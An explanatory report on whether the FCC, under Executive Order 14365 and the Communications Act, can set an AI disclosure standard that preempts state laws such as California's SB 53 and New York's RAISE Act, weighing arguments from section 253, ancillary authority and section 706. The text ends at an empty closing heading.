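# Whether the FCC can set a federal AI disclosure standard that overrides state laws

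## What the executive order asks of the FCC, and what has happened since

On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which instructs US federal agencies on state artificial intelligence (AI) laws. Section 6 requires the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications by telephone, radio, television, satellite and cable, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The order itself does not override any state law. The FCC can do so only if Congress has given it the power. Any such power would come from the Communications Act of 1934, which Congress wrote for the telephone and the radio and amended heavily in 1996. No court has decided whether the Act covers AI models.

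An executive order binds officials of the executive branch. A president can use one to announce a policy and direct agencies' work, but changing the law that applies to states and companies generally takes an act of Congress. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that this order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". In the order's opening section, Trump concedes that his administration "must act with the Congress" to obtain a national standard. The law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), written for clients a week after the signing, likewise says that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress intervenes. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) collected headlines from the New York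 Times, CNN, CNBC, NBC and the Guardian that wrongly said Trump had blocked the states from regulating AI.

The headlines described what lawyers call preemption, the displacement of a state law by federal law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, under which valid federal law prevails over state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly. A court can also find conflict preemption when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. An agency's regulations can preempt state law as well, but the general rule, as Bullock states it, is that Congress must have granted the agency authority, expressly or by implication, to make the regulations and to displace state laws inconsistent with them. A president cannot supply that authority if Congress has not granted it. Section 9 of Trump's order leaves each agency's statutory authority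 unchanged and requires officials to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law".

The FCC has to find its authority in the Communications Act, much of which depends on a distinction between telecommunications services and information services. A telecommunications service offers the public, for a fee, transmission of the user's own information without change. In an ordinary telephone call, for example, the company carries the caller's voice to the other end unaltered. Title II of the Act regulates these services closely. An information service offers a capability to generate, store, process or retrieve information via telecommunications, as email and voicemail do. It falls under Title I, which gives the FCC little power to regulate. A chatbot composes new text in reply to a prompt, which is hard to describe as carrying the user's message unchanged, and Bullock regards this as the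 fundamental obstacle to FCC preemption. The main dispute is whether some other part of the Act lets the FCC get around that obstacle.

### Section 6 and its timetable

Section 6 of the executive order, a single sentence, requires the FCC's chairman to consult the president's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto and to open a proceeding on whether the agency should adopt a "Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override any state laws in conflict with it. The Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, published the order on 16 December.

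Section 6 of the order requires the FCC chairman only to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI. *President Trump Issues Executive Order on AI* (2025), a legal blog post, omits the "whether" and mistakenly describes the instruction as one to start a proceeding "to adopt" standards. FCC proceedings usually begin with a notice of inquiry, which gathers comments, or a notice of proposed rulemaking, which puts forward a draft rule. A binding rule would then need a vote of the commissioners, after the public has had a chance to comment on the proposal. The commissioners could also end the proceeding without a rule, for instance because they concluded that they lack the authority. Section 6 sets no deadline for a decision.

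The FCC's deadline to start its proceeding depends on the Commerce Department. Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days from the signing to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws, identifying "onerous" ones that conflict with the order's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. At a minimum, the evaluation must identify laws that require AI models to alter their truthful outputs, and laws that may compel developers or deployers to disclose or report information in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The FCC's own 90 days begin only when Commerce publishes the evaluation. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a law firm's guide to the order, describes the same sequence.

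Commerce's deadline to publish was 11 March 2026, 90 days after the signing. The FCC's 90 days start when Commerce publishes, not at the signing, so if Commerce had published on 11 March, the FCC's chairman would have had until 9 June.

The FCC chairman's deadline for opening a proceeding runs from Commerce's list, but nothing in section 6 prevents the FCC from opening one earlier on its own initiative. The list does not obviously settle which laws a standard would displace, because section 6 refers to "conflicting" state laws and not to the laws on the list. A standard could in principle override a state law that Commerce never named.

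### The state laws in view

Section 6 refers to "conflicting State laws" without naming any. Bullock thinks the phrase likely refers to transparency laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which are the closest state counterparts to a federal reporting and disclosure standard. Illinois has since added a third such law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three as laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models.

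SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit their models' severe risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. It will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. The catastrophes legislators had in mind include a biological weapons attack, a power outage and a large-scale hack, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

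Illinois SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, borrows from both laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds a requirement that developers hire an independent auditor to review whether they comply with their own policies. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026), called it the first state law to require such audits every year, starting in 2028. Because an audit is not quite the same as a disclosure, a federal standard confined to reporting might not override the audit requirement, depending on how the FCC wrote it.

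These laws also help show what sort of disclosure section 6 is about. Its subject is "AI models", and the comparable state laws impose duties on the companies that build them. Section 6 does not mention broadcasts or labels, unlike the FCC's 2024 proposal that the broadcasters it licenses disclose AI-generated content in political advertisements.

It is less clear now than before the signing whether the White House still intends to target SB 53. A draft of the order leaked in November 2025 under a blunter title, "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States*. The draft criticised SB 53 and Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination by name, and dismissed the idea of catastrophic risk from AI as speculative. The signed order keeps only the criticism of Colorado. Bullock took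 the deletion as a modest signal, and lowered the chance that the administration would target SB 53 and similar laws from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". That seems about right. Section 4 still directs Commerce towards laws that compel developers to disclose or report, as a transparency law does, although Commerce would have to argue that the compulsion is unconstitutional.

### What the agencies have done

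Commerce missed its deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported on 24 April 2026 that agencies had neither completed nor publicly announced three items due on 11 March: Commerce's evaluation, Commerce's rules tying broadband money to state AI laws, and a policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FCC's 90 days had therefore not begun. Spokespeople for the FCC and Commerce did not respond to Axios, and a White House official promised more progress in the coming weeks and months. By then the administration had produced one thing the order called for, a legislative recommendation to Congress, which Axios described as four pages long and closer to a list of priorities than a plan.

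AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026*, however, reports that Commerce published the evaluation on 11 March, exactly on time, and found four laws onerous: Colorado's AI Act, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a California law on disclosing training data. Axios is more reliable on this point, because its reporters asked the agencies and the White House about the evaluation some six weeks after the supposed publication, and nobody they quoted pointed to a finished document. *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, also reports that Commerce missed the deadline. The wiki's list overlaps heavily with lawyers' predictions from before March, so its entry may be a prediction mistakenly recorded as an event.

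Most activity since April has been outside the FCC. On 1 July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement about state AI laws and the FTC Act. That vote responds to a separate directive in section 7 and does not start the FCC's deadline. The Justice Department, which section 3 directed to challenge state AI laws in court, sued over Colorado's AI Act, and Colorado replaced the Act in May before any court ruled. Both the FTC vote and the lawsuit are reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). An Associated Press story carried by ABC News in June seems to conflict with the account of the lawsuit, since it reported no indication from the White House that the administration had gone to court against a state's AI law.

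The order makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain funds left over from a federal broadband programme, so Commerce's rules for those funds cannot take full effect without the list of those laws. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that on 30 September six senators from both parties were still pressing Commerce for its guidance on how states could use the money. This is further evidence that the list is delayed, but only weak evidence, because the senators were complaining about the guidance as a whole.

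A newer executive order has not changed the FCC's task. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that the change applies to future official documents and does not immediately alter earlier presidential actions. Section 6 therefore still refers to "AI models", though an FCC notice under it might use the new name for the same technology.

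Meanwhile, by June, state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. MultiState credits the threat to broadband money with persuading lawmakers in Virginia to hold back on AI legislation, even without any preemption. In Utah, the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill this year that would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, but he plans to reintroduce it in the coming session. If it passes, the FCC would have another transparency law to consider.

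As of early December 2026, no FCC proceeding under section 6 has come to public notice, and neither has the Commerce evaluation that would set its deadline. Broadband Breakfast's 29 November review of a year of federal attempts to override state AI laws listed the executive order, the legislative framework and the FTC's proposed statement, but no Commerce list or FCC docket. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described the argument on 2 December as one about what Congress should do, with bills pending there. This coverage doesn't prove that no evaluation or proceeding exists, and the Axios article from April is still the most direct statement on the point. State AI laws have come up in two FCC dockets on communications infrastructure, but both were opened before the order and neither is the proceeding that section 6 calls for. Duane Morris'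 *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down* recounts that 23 state attorneys general have told the FCC in those dockets to leave the state laws alone.

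## The case that the FCC has the authority

The main argument that the FCC can override state AI laws rests on section 253 of the Communications Act, which bars state and local rules that prohibit, or effectively prohibit, anyone from providing a telecommunications service. Supporters argue that the companies running telephone and fibre networks increasingly depend on AI, so a state law that restricts AI can restrict the service those companies provide. This argument does not require them to show that a chatbot is a telecommunications service. PYMNTS, a news site covering payments and technology, reports that telecommunications providers and trade associations point to AI's role in managing networks, serving customers and detecting fraud.

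### From the AI Action Plan to the FCC's notices

The argument predates the executive order. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended that the FCC "evaluate whether state AI regulations interfere with" its ability to carry out its duties and use its powers under the Communications Act. The recommendation concerned the FCC's existing duties and powers and did not propose a disclosure standard for AI models.

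FCC Chairman Brendan Carr tied the idea to section 253 in September 2025, when he spoke of state and local laws that effectively prohibit the deployment of "modern infrastructure". That phrase is broader than the statute, which protects the provision of a telecommunications service. A data centre may be modern infrastructure without providing one. Carr welcomed the executive order in December, but at a House hearing on 14 January 2026 he called himself "open-minded" about the outcome, which is weaker than claiming that the FCC already has the power.

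The FCC's formal work on state AI laws began on 30 September 2025, when the commissioners voted unanimously to issue two notices about obstacles to communications networks. Bonner and Tate, lawyers at the firm HWG, described both in a client alert. One was a notice of inquiry on wireline networks (WC Docket 25-253), in which the FCC invited comment on whether state or local limits on the use of AI were effectively prohibiting wireline telecommunications services. The other was a notice of proposed rulemaking on wireless networks (WT Docket 25-276), in which it asked similar questions about mobile service.

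The FCC's wireless notice, *Build America* (2025), contains four paragraphs on AI. The FCC says that mobile operators use AI to manage and optimise their networks and face a "complex landscape" of state and local AI rules. It asks for examples of rules that limit operators' use of AI tools, and asks commenters to "provide legal theories" on how sections 253 and 332(c)(7) would let it preempt such rules.

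That request suggests the FCC had not settled on a theory of its own. Elsewhere in the notice, the FCC gave specific examples, such as temporary bans on 5G in Keene, New Hampshire, and Hawaii County, and explained why they appeared to violate section 253. In the AI paragraphs, it named no state law and cited only a count of more than 75 new AI measures adopted during 2025.

Both notices concern barriers to building and running networks, and the FCC did not propose in either one that AI developers report or disclose anything. Carr introduced the wireless proposal as part of a "Permitting Reform Edition" of the FCC's agenda (Carr 2025, *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*). He again described the task as permitting reform when the wireline docket came back to the commissioners in June 2026 (Carr 2026, *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*).

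By June 2026 the FCC's wireline proposals no longer addressed state AI laws. The FCC's *Build America* (2026) proposed to presume that a state or local government violates section 253 if it takes more than 120 days to act on a project's permits. It also proposed to limit permit fees to the government's actual costs, to count free goods and services towards those fees, and to stop governments from adding requirements because a telecommunications network also carries other services. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide to the proposal, *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026), comments were due by 21 September and replies by 5 November, so the FCC can now move to a final rule.

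The FCC said it was reviewing complaints about particular state and local requirements to decide whether to open a preemption proceeding on its own initiative. Those requirements could in principle include a state AI law, but the FCC did not identify one.

The request for legal theories appeared in the FCC's wireless docket, where comments were due by 31 December 2025 and replies by 15 January 2026. As of early December 2026, no decision on state AI laws from that docket was publicly known.

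### How section 253 could reach a state AI law

Section 253(a) provides that no state or local statute, regulation or other legal requirement "may prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" any entity's ability to provide "any interstate or intrastate telecommunications service". The words "have the effect of" matter most to supporters, because they allow the FCC to judge a law by its consequences, so a law can violate the section without mentioning telephones or networks.

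Congress included exceptions in section 253. Section 253(b) lets states impose requirements that treat competitors neutrally and are necessary for certain purposes, including protecting public safety and welfare and safeguarding consumers' rights. Section 253(c) lets state and local governments manage public rights-of-way, such as the streets under which companies lay cable, and charge fair and reasonable compensation for their use.

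Section 253(d) requires the FCC, after giving notice and taking public comment, to preempt the enforcement of any state or local requirement that violates section 253(a) or (b), but only as far as needed to cure the violation. The FCC has used this power against exclusive local franchises and duplicative fees, among other things. It has usually ruled on particular requirements, but in June 2026 it tentatively concluded that it could also write general rules on what violates section 253(a).

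Section 332(c)(7), the other provision in the FCC's request, uses the same language about prohibiting service, but it applies to state and local "regulation of the placement, construction, and modification of personal wireless service facilities", such as mobile phone towers and antennas. It might cover a city that required an AI safety review before approving a tower. A law requiring an AI developer to publish a safety framework does not regulate antenna placement, so the argument for FCC authority relies mainly on section 253.

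The argument then depends on how much interference amounts to an effective prohibition. In its 2018 Small Cell Order, which covered the small antennas that carriers attach to poles for 5G, the FCC reaffirmed a test from a 1997 decision about payphones. Under that test, a state or local requirement effectively prohibits service if it "materially inhibits" a provider's ability to engage in activities related to providing that service. According to the order, as quoted in the FCC's wireless notice, a requirement can do this by obstructing a company that wants to introduce new services or improve existing ones. The company does not have to show that its customers have no service.

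In *City of Portland v. United States* (2020), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld most of the order, including its limits on fees and permit delays, but struck down some of its restrictions on local aesthetic rules. The court relied partly on *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024. INCOMPAS, a trade association for competitive communications companies, argues in a 2025 filing that the plain meaning of section 253 leads to the same result without deference.

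INCOMPAS extends the argument from networks to AI. In comments filed in the wireline docket in November 2025, it said its members are developing or using AI to detect robocalls and fraud from call data, route traffic, answer customers' questions, and convert text to speech for people with disabilities. INCOMPAS argues that a state can materially inhibit a carrier's service by prohibiting, conditioning or delaying the use of these tools. The FCC could then preempt the state law under section 253(d).

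Suppose a state required months of impact assessment before any company could use an automated system to block suspicious calls. A telephone company could argue that the delay prevented it from improving its service, citing the Small Cell Order's language on improvements. The state could answer that its law protects consumers and treats competitors alike, as section 253(b) requires. The FCC would have to weigh both claims, but the company would have a reasonably direct argument under the existing test.

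INCOMPAS also extends the argument to laws that affect network construction. It warns that states may demand certificates of compliance with AI rules before they approve fibre or data centres, and that differing state laws may discourage investment in national networks. The Small Cell Order lends some support to the complaint about differing laws, because the FCC counted the combined effect of many localities' fees as well as the effect of each fee. But the FCC reasoned that high fees in one place use up money that a carrier could spend building elsewhere, and supporters would need comparable evidence for the cost of complying with AI laws.

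The same fibre often carries telephone calls, internet traffic and data for AI services, so INCOMPAS asks the FCC to confirm that section 253 protects such shared networks. In its June 2026 proposal, the FCC tentatively concluded that a network that can provide telecommunications services keeps its section 253 protection when it also carries other services. It said that state regulation of broadband prices, for example, could frustrate telecommunications services on a shared network. This part of the proposal probably helps supporters of AI preemption the most, although it concerns the network and not the AI models whose data passes through it.

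### The evidence from industry

The main weakness in the industry's case is that it names no service that a state AI law has blocked. INCOMPAS cites several laws, but most of the harms it describes are hypothetical. It says states "might" adopt certification requirements, and that other conditions could deter investment "if enacted". It asks the FCC to collect specific examples from providers. By contrast, the same filing includes annexes of examples on permits and fees, and describes members abandoning projects that local charges had made uneconomic.

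Of the state laws named, California's SB 53 most resembles the proposed disclosure standard. INCOMPAS objects that SB 53 selects developers by their revenue and computing power instead of their models' capabilities, and that many foreign competitors may escape it. Neither objection shows how SB 53 would stop a carrier from providing a telecommunications service. The law imposes duties on developers of the most powerful models, and a telephone company that only uses such a model is not its developer.

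Colorado's SB 24-205 was a better example for the industry. It imposed documentation and transparency duties on "high-risk" AI systems that make consequential decisions, a category INCOMPAS thought broad enough to include carriers' voice and fraud-detection systems. But Colorado has since replaced the law. INCOMPAS also cites New York City's requirement for bias audits of hiring software, which affects carriers more as employers than as telephone providers. Its Texas example is a law that created an AI advisory council, which does not by itself prevent carriers from doing anything.

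Other industry submissions that the FCC cites add little on this point. According to the FCC's summary, CTIA, the wireless trade association, encouraged it to consider whether state and local broadband laws could impede the development of AI. That is nearly the reverse of the section 253 argument, which is that AI laws impede telecommunications. The FCC's 2026 proposal also cites the US Chamber of Commerce as supporting permit deadlines and batch processing of similar applications, but those requests concern local permits, not state AI laws.

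State attorneys general also reject the premise, arguing in comments published by the California Attorney General that AI covers a wide range of information services outside section 253.

### How much the argument would achieve

Even if a court accepted the whole section 253 argument, the FCC would gain only the power to remove particular obstacles to telecommunications. For instance, it could stop a state from enforcing a restriction on a carrier's robocall filter. Section 253(d) allows preemption only to the extent necessary, so the state could probably still apply the same law to a hospital, bank or AI developer whose conduct did not hinder telecommunications.

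INCOMPAS accepts much of this limit. It says its proposal "does not regulate AI models writ large" and that states could still regulate AI in other contexts. If the FCC finds its powers insufficient for broader AI rules that burden networks indirectly, INCOMPAS wants it to ask Congress for targeted legislation.

Section 6 of the executive order contemplates a federal reporting and disclosure duty that would replace conflicting state duties. Section 253 limits what states may do but imposes no duties on AI developers, so the FCC needs authority from elsewhere in the Act to replace a state requirement with a federal one.

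### A precedent for a disclosure rule

The FCC might rely on ancillary authority, its implied power to regulate something within its general jurisdiction when that is needed to carry out a duty the Act expressly gives it. INCOMPAS proposes this power as a fallback for protecting broadband construction. It cites *United States v. Southwestern Cable* (1968), in which the Supreme Court let the FCC regulate cable television as part of its responsibility for broadcasting, before Congress had passed a law on cable. Supporters of an AI standard could argue that the FCC has applied old statutes to new technologies before, and could also cite later rulings in its favour on internet telephony. But INCOMPAS warns that the FCC must tie any ancillary action to a specific statutory duty.

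The closest precedent for a disclosure duty is the transparency rule in the FCC's 2018 Restoring Internet Freedom Order, which repealed most federal net neutrality rules. The FCC classified broadband internet access as an information service and gave up Title II regulation of it, but still required internet providers to publish accurate information about their network management, performance and commercial terms. The FCC therefore imposed a disclosure duty on an information service, which is the most natural category for a chatbot.

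The FCC based its transparency rule for internet providers on section 257 of the Communications Act. In that section, Congress had told the agency to identify and eliminate barriers that keep entrepreneurs and small businesses out of the telecommunications and information services markets, and to report on them to Congress every three years. The FCC reasoned that the providers' disclosures would help it find those barriers. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019). The same court had suggested in *Comcast v. FCC* (2010) that the FCC might require disclosures from "regulated entities" to gather data for a report to Congress.

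Section 257 could support an argument for the FCC's authority, although neither INCOMPAS nor the FCC's request for legal theories on AI relies on it. The argument would be that AI models are information services and that small companies may face barriers to entering that market. Under this argument, the FCC could require the largest developers to disclose information because it has to identify such barriers and needs that information to do so.

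Using the 2018 rule as precedent for an AI disclosure standard would stretch it a long way. The rule bound companies that sell access to the internet, whose networks and services the FCC had overseen for years. An AI developer may sell no communications service, and it is doubtful that such a company counts as a "regulated entity". Congress also moved the reporting duty to another section in 2018, where it concerns competition in the "communications marketplace".

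A further difficulty is that a section 257 rule would have to help the FCC find obstacles to small businesses, such as a dominant firm's terms for access to its models, while state transparency laws deal with catastrophic risks. The FCC would learn very little about barriers to market entry from a developer's plan for preventing its model from helping to make a biological weapon.

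## The case that the Communications Act does not reach AI models

People on both sides of the dispute over state AI laws think the Communications Act gives the FCC no power over AI models. Lawrence Spiwak, president of the Phoenix Center, a communications policy think tank, wants Congress to replace the states' laws with one national framework, but his *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?* calls it "highly unlikely" that the FCC could override them under the present statute. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that has long supported net neutrality rules, answers "No" in *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* Bullock found that experts on the FCC's powers "almost universally agree" on this point. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) opposed preemption in both of the FCC's dockets, arguing that Congress never gave the agency the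 jurisdiction.

State attorneys general have made the most detailed objections. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia filed *Reply Comments of the States of Arizona, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware* (Weiser, Mayes, Bonta and colleagues, 2025) in the wireline docket on 17 December 2025. Nineteen signed a nearly identical filing, *Reply Comments of the States of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Hawai'i* (2026), in the wireless docket on 15 January 2026. Michigan joined the second filing, while Arizona, the District of Columbia, New Mexico, Rhode Island and Utah did not sign it. Most of the signatories are Democrats, but Tennessee's Republican attorney general signed both filings and Utah's signed the first.

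### Classifying a chatbot under the Act

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to explain a clause in a lease. The question travels over the internet to a data centre, the model composes an answer, and the answer travels back. Sending the question might count as telecommunications, since the question arrives unchanged. But the chatbot company sells the answer, which the user did not write, rather than delivery of the question.

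Supporters of FCC authority can best reply that carriers also use AI inside their networks. The Act's definition of an information service excludes any capability used to manage or operate a telecommunications system, so a model that routes telephone calls could count as part of the telephone service. But this argument covers only the carrier's use of the model, because the developer who supplied it still offers no transmission to the public.

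A chatbot looks much more like an information service. The attorneys general call AI "a classic information service", citing a ride-hailing app, a shopping site's product rankings and a chatbot as examples. If they are right, AI falls under Title I.

Feld also doubts that AI is still an information service. In *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC* (January 2025), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit set aside the FCC's 2024 net neutrality rules and held that broadband internet access is itself an information service. The FCC treats telecommunications and information services as mutually exclusive. An information service must by definition be offered "via telecommunications", but in Feld's view a chatbot reaches its users via another information service, broadband. The same would be true of any other internet application.

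Feld's argument probably goes too far. The Act distinguishes telecommunications, which is transmission, from a telecommunications service, which is the sale of transmission to the public. A broadband company still transmits data even if the product it sells is an information service, so a chatbot can reach people via telecommunications. The Sixth Circuit also wrote, in a passage the attorneys general quote, that "everyone agrees" that edge providers (companies such as Netflix and Google that supply content over the internet) offer information services. Supporters of FCC authority can use both points against Feld, but the points would only place AI under Title I.

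The word "service" raises a further difficulty. Section 6 of the executive order concerns AI models, and some developers release models that people can download and run offline on their own computers. It is hard to identify any communications service that such a developer provides.

### Section 253 and disclosure laws

Supporters can concede all of this and still rely on section 253, because a state AI law might hinder a telephone company however AI is classified. The attorneys general answer that the industry's comments confuse "the mere use of software" with the provision of a telecommunications service. They cite *Sprint v. County of San Diego* (2008), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a local rule had to actually or effectively prohibit service, and that the mere possibility of a prohibition was not enough. They say nobody has tried to show that a state AI law does so. Blair Levin,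 an analyst at the research firm New Street, had told investors in August 2025 that, as far as he could tell, no state AI law blocked a company from providing telecommunications, according to Communications Daily's *FCC Could Likely Do Little to Curb State Regulation of AI*.

The CPAC Foundation, a conservative group, comes closest to applying section 253 to a disclosure law. According to the attorneys general's wireless filing, it told the FCC that state requirements for AI studies, audits or disclosures can act as indirect moratoria. The argument is reasonable where a carrier must finish an audit before it can switch on a fraud filter. It is much weaker against California's SB 53, which puts the duty on the developer. A carrier would have to show that the duty kept a model off the market or made it much more expensive, and that the carrier's own telephone service suffered as a result.

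Even if a state law did effectively prohibit a service, it could survive under the exceptions in section 253(b), which cover universal service, public safety, the quality of telecommunications services, and consumers' rights. A state would have an obvious argument that a law meant to prevent biological attacks protects public safety, and a similar one that a law making companies tell customers when they are talking to a machine safeguards consumers. Supporters of preemption would reply that the law must also be "necessary", and that the state would have to explain why other states manage without the same rule.

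The attorneys general would rather keep state AI laws outside section 253 than have to justify each one under section 253(b). They object that states have legitimate interests in AI well beyond the four that section 253(b) lists. Their main example is a state court that disciplines a lawyer for filing a brief full of citations invented by AI. They also list laws on deepfakes, on rents set by AI and on consumers' right to opt out of automated decisions.

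Section 332 adds little to the case for FCC preemption, even outside the part on towers and antennas. In section 332(c)(3), which Spiwak examines, Congress itself barred states from regulating mobile operators' rates and market entry. The FCC's role there is to rule on petitions from states that want to regulate rates again, and states may still regulate "other terms and conditions" of mobile service.

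### Ancillary authority

If no provision covers AI models directly, the FCC could invoke its implied powers, known as ancillary authority. Feld relies on two cases about the limits of those powers, both of which the FCC lost in the D.C. Circuit.

In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), the court struck down an FCC order that required manufacturers to build digital television receivers that recognised a "broadcast flag", a code in the signal that restricted the redistribution of a programme. The FCC's general jurisdiction covered transmission, and the flag affected what a device did with a programme after the transmission had ended. Feld reads the case as excluding whatever happens before or after transmission from that jurisdiction. A model composes its answer after the user's question has been transmitted and before the answer is sent back. A developer's safety tests, which a disclosure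 standard would presumably cover, may take place months before anyone sends the model a question.

In *MPAA v. FCC* (2002), the Motion Picture Association of America challenged an FCC requirement that broadcasters provide video description, a narration of on-screen action for blind viewers. Congress had told the FCC to write rules on closed captions for deaf viewers but had asked only for a report on video description. The court held that the FCC's general power over broadcasting did not let it make stations create particular content, and refused to treat video description as an extension of captioning. Congress authorized video description rules in 2010.

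The comparison with AI is loose because a safety framework differs from a television programme. But a disclosure standard would also make companies produce material, and the FCC would again need to identify a responsibility that Congress had assigned to it. Duties to promote telephone service or broadband are very different from a duty to monitor the risks of AI models.

Supporters' best precedent is internet telephony. As Feld acknowledges, the FCC used ancillary authority to preempt state regulation of internet calling without officially placing those services under Title II. Supporters could add that some AI operates during a transmission, such as a tool that translates a call as the two people speak. This would answer the objection from the broadcast flag case for that tool, but not for a company that only develops models. A possible argument from section 257, which concerns barriers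 facing small businesses, has the same problem. That section might supply the statutory responsibility that ancillary authority requires, but AI models would still have to fall within the FCC's general jurisdiction.

### The Act's general provisions

Section 201(b) of the Act prohibits unjust and unreasonable practices in common carriers' communications services. A chatbot company is not a common carrier, so the prohibition does not apply to it. Section 201(b) also lets the FCC make rules needed to carry out the Act, and the Supreme Court read that power broadly in *AT&T v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999). Supporters could cite that decision, but they would still have to name a provision about AI models for the FCC to carry out. Section 303 gives the FCC wide powers over radio, including mobile networks, but Feld finds it hard to think of a wireless use that state AI laws would disturb.

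Section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 looks more promising. Section 706(a) directs the FCC and state utility commissions to encourage the deployment of "advanced telecommunications capability", which in practice means broadband, by methods that include removing "barriers to infrastructure investment". Section 706(b) requires the FCC to check each year whether deployment is reasonable and timely, and to act at once if it is not. Supporters could argue that AI increases demand for networks, and that conflicting state AI laws discourage companies from building them.

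It is unsettled whether section 706 gives the FCC any power. The FCC originally read it as a statement of policy, decided in 2010 that it conferred authority, returned to its original reading in 2018, and decided again in 2024 that it conferred authority. The Sixth Circuit struck down the 2024 rules without ruling on this point. Feld concludes that the 2018 reading is back in force, while Spiwak calls the position "murky".

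Spiwak's more important objection is that section 706 never mentions preemption. Spiwak argues that even if the section gives the FCC some authority, the FCC cannot use it to override state law without a clear statement from Congress. The wording supports this, since section 706(a) gives the same instruction to state commissions as to the FCC. The section is also only weakly connected to disclosure. Making an AI developer publish a safety framework is not an obvious barrier to infrastructure investment, unlike delaying a fibre route.

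The Commerce Department had a stronger legal basis than the FCC does when, under President Biden, it tried to require developers of the most advanced models to report to the government. It relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which authorizes the government to gather information. That attempt was also controversial, and Bullock knows of no comparable power for the FCC.

### Why a creative reading is harder to defend now

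For 40 years, *Chevron* deference helped agencies that wanted to read an old statute broadly. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Under *Chevron*, courts upheld the FCC when it said section 706 conferred authority, and later upheld it when it said the section did not. A court today would have to choose the better reading, whichever one the FCC preferred.

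A second obstacle is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political significance. The attorneys general cite the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to block a federal rule that would have required workers at large companies to be vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested regularly. The agency behind that rule clearly had power over workplace safety, but the Court did not think this extended to a general public health measure. The attorneys general also cite *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), under which Congress must be "unmistakably clear" when it means to alter the usual balance between federal and state power.

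Supporters could reply that a disclosure standard is not a major question. It would bind a few large developers, and Bullock notes that all of them already publish safety protocols of the kind SB 53 requires. This is a fair point about cost, but a court would also consider that the FCC has never claimed this power before and that the subject is politically important. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. Feld thinks the precedents make this "not even a close call", but cautions that the present Supreme Court has been so favourable to the Trump administration that no outcome is certain.

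The attorneys general also argue that the FCC's two 2025 notices are so vague that they violate the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to tell the public what they are considering. Neither notice defines artificial intelligence, names a state law that the FCC might preempt, or identifies a harm to telecommunications. The term "artificial intelligence" could cover anything from a chatbot to IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, and the industry groups that support preemption do not define it either. The vagueness would be a serious problem if the FCC issued a preemption rule directly from its wireless notice. It matters less for the proposed disclosure standard, because the FCC would need a new notice for that and could define the term there.

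### Spiwak's warning about success

Spiwak worries that stretching the Act to cover state AI laws could open "a Pandora's Box" and vastly expand the FCC's powers. AI is a general-purpose technology, so if the Act covered it because networks use it, or because it uses networks, the Act would cover much of the economy. The attorneys general make a similar point, using self-driving cars and the practice of law as examples.

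If the FCC had authority over AI models, later commissions would inherit it, which is a danger for anyone who wants light regulation. Spiwak writes that "what one Commission can do the next Commission can undo". The FCC reclassified broadband each time the presidency changed parties, from Obama to Trump to Biden. A future majority could likewise replace a minimal AI disclosure standard with a demanding one, or with rules on how companies build the models. Spiwak therefore wants supporters of preemption to focus on legislation.

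### What the FCC can regulate about AI

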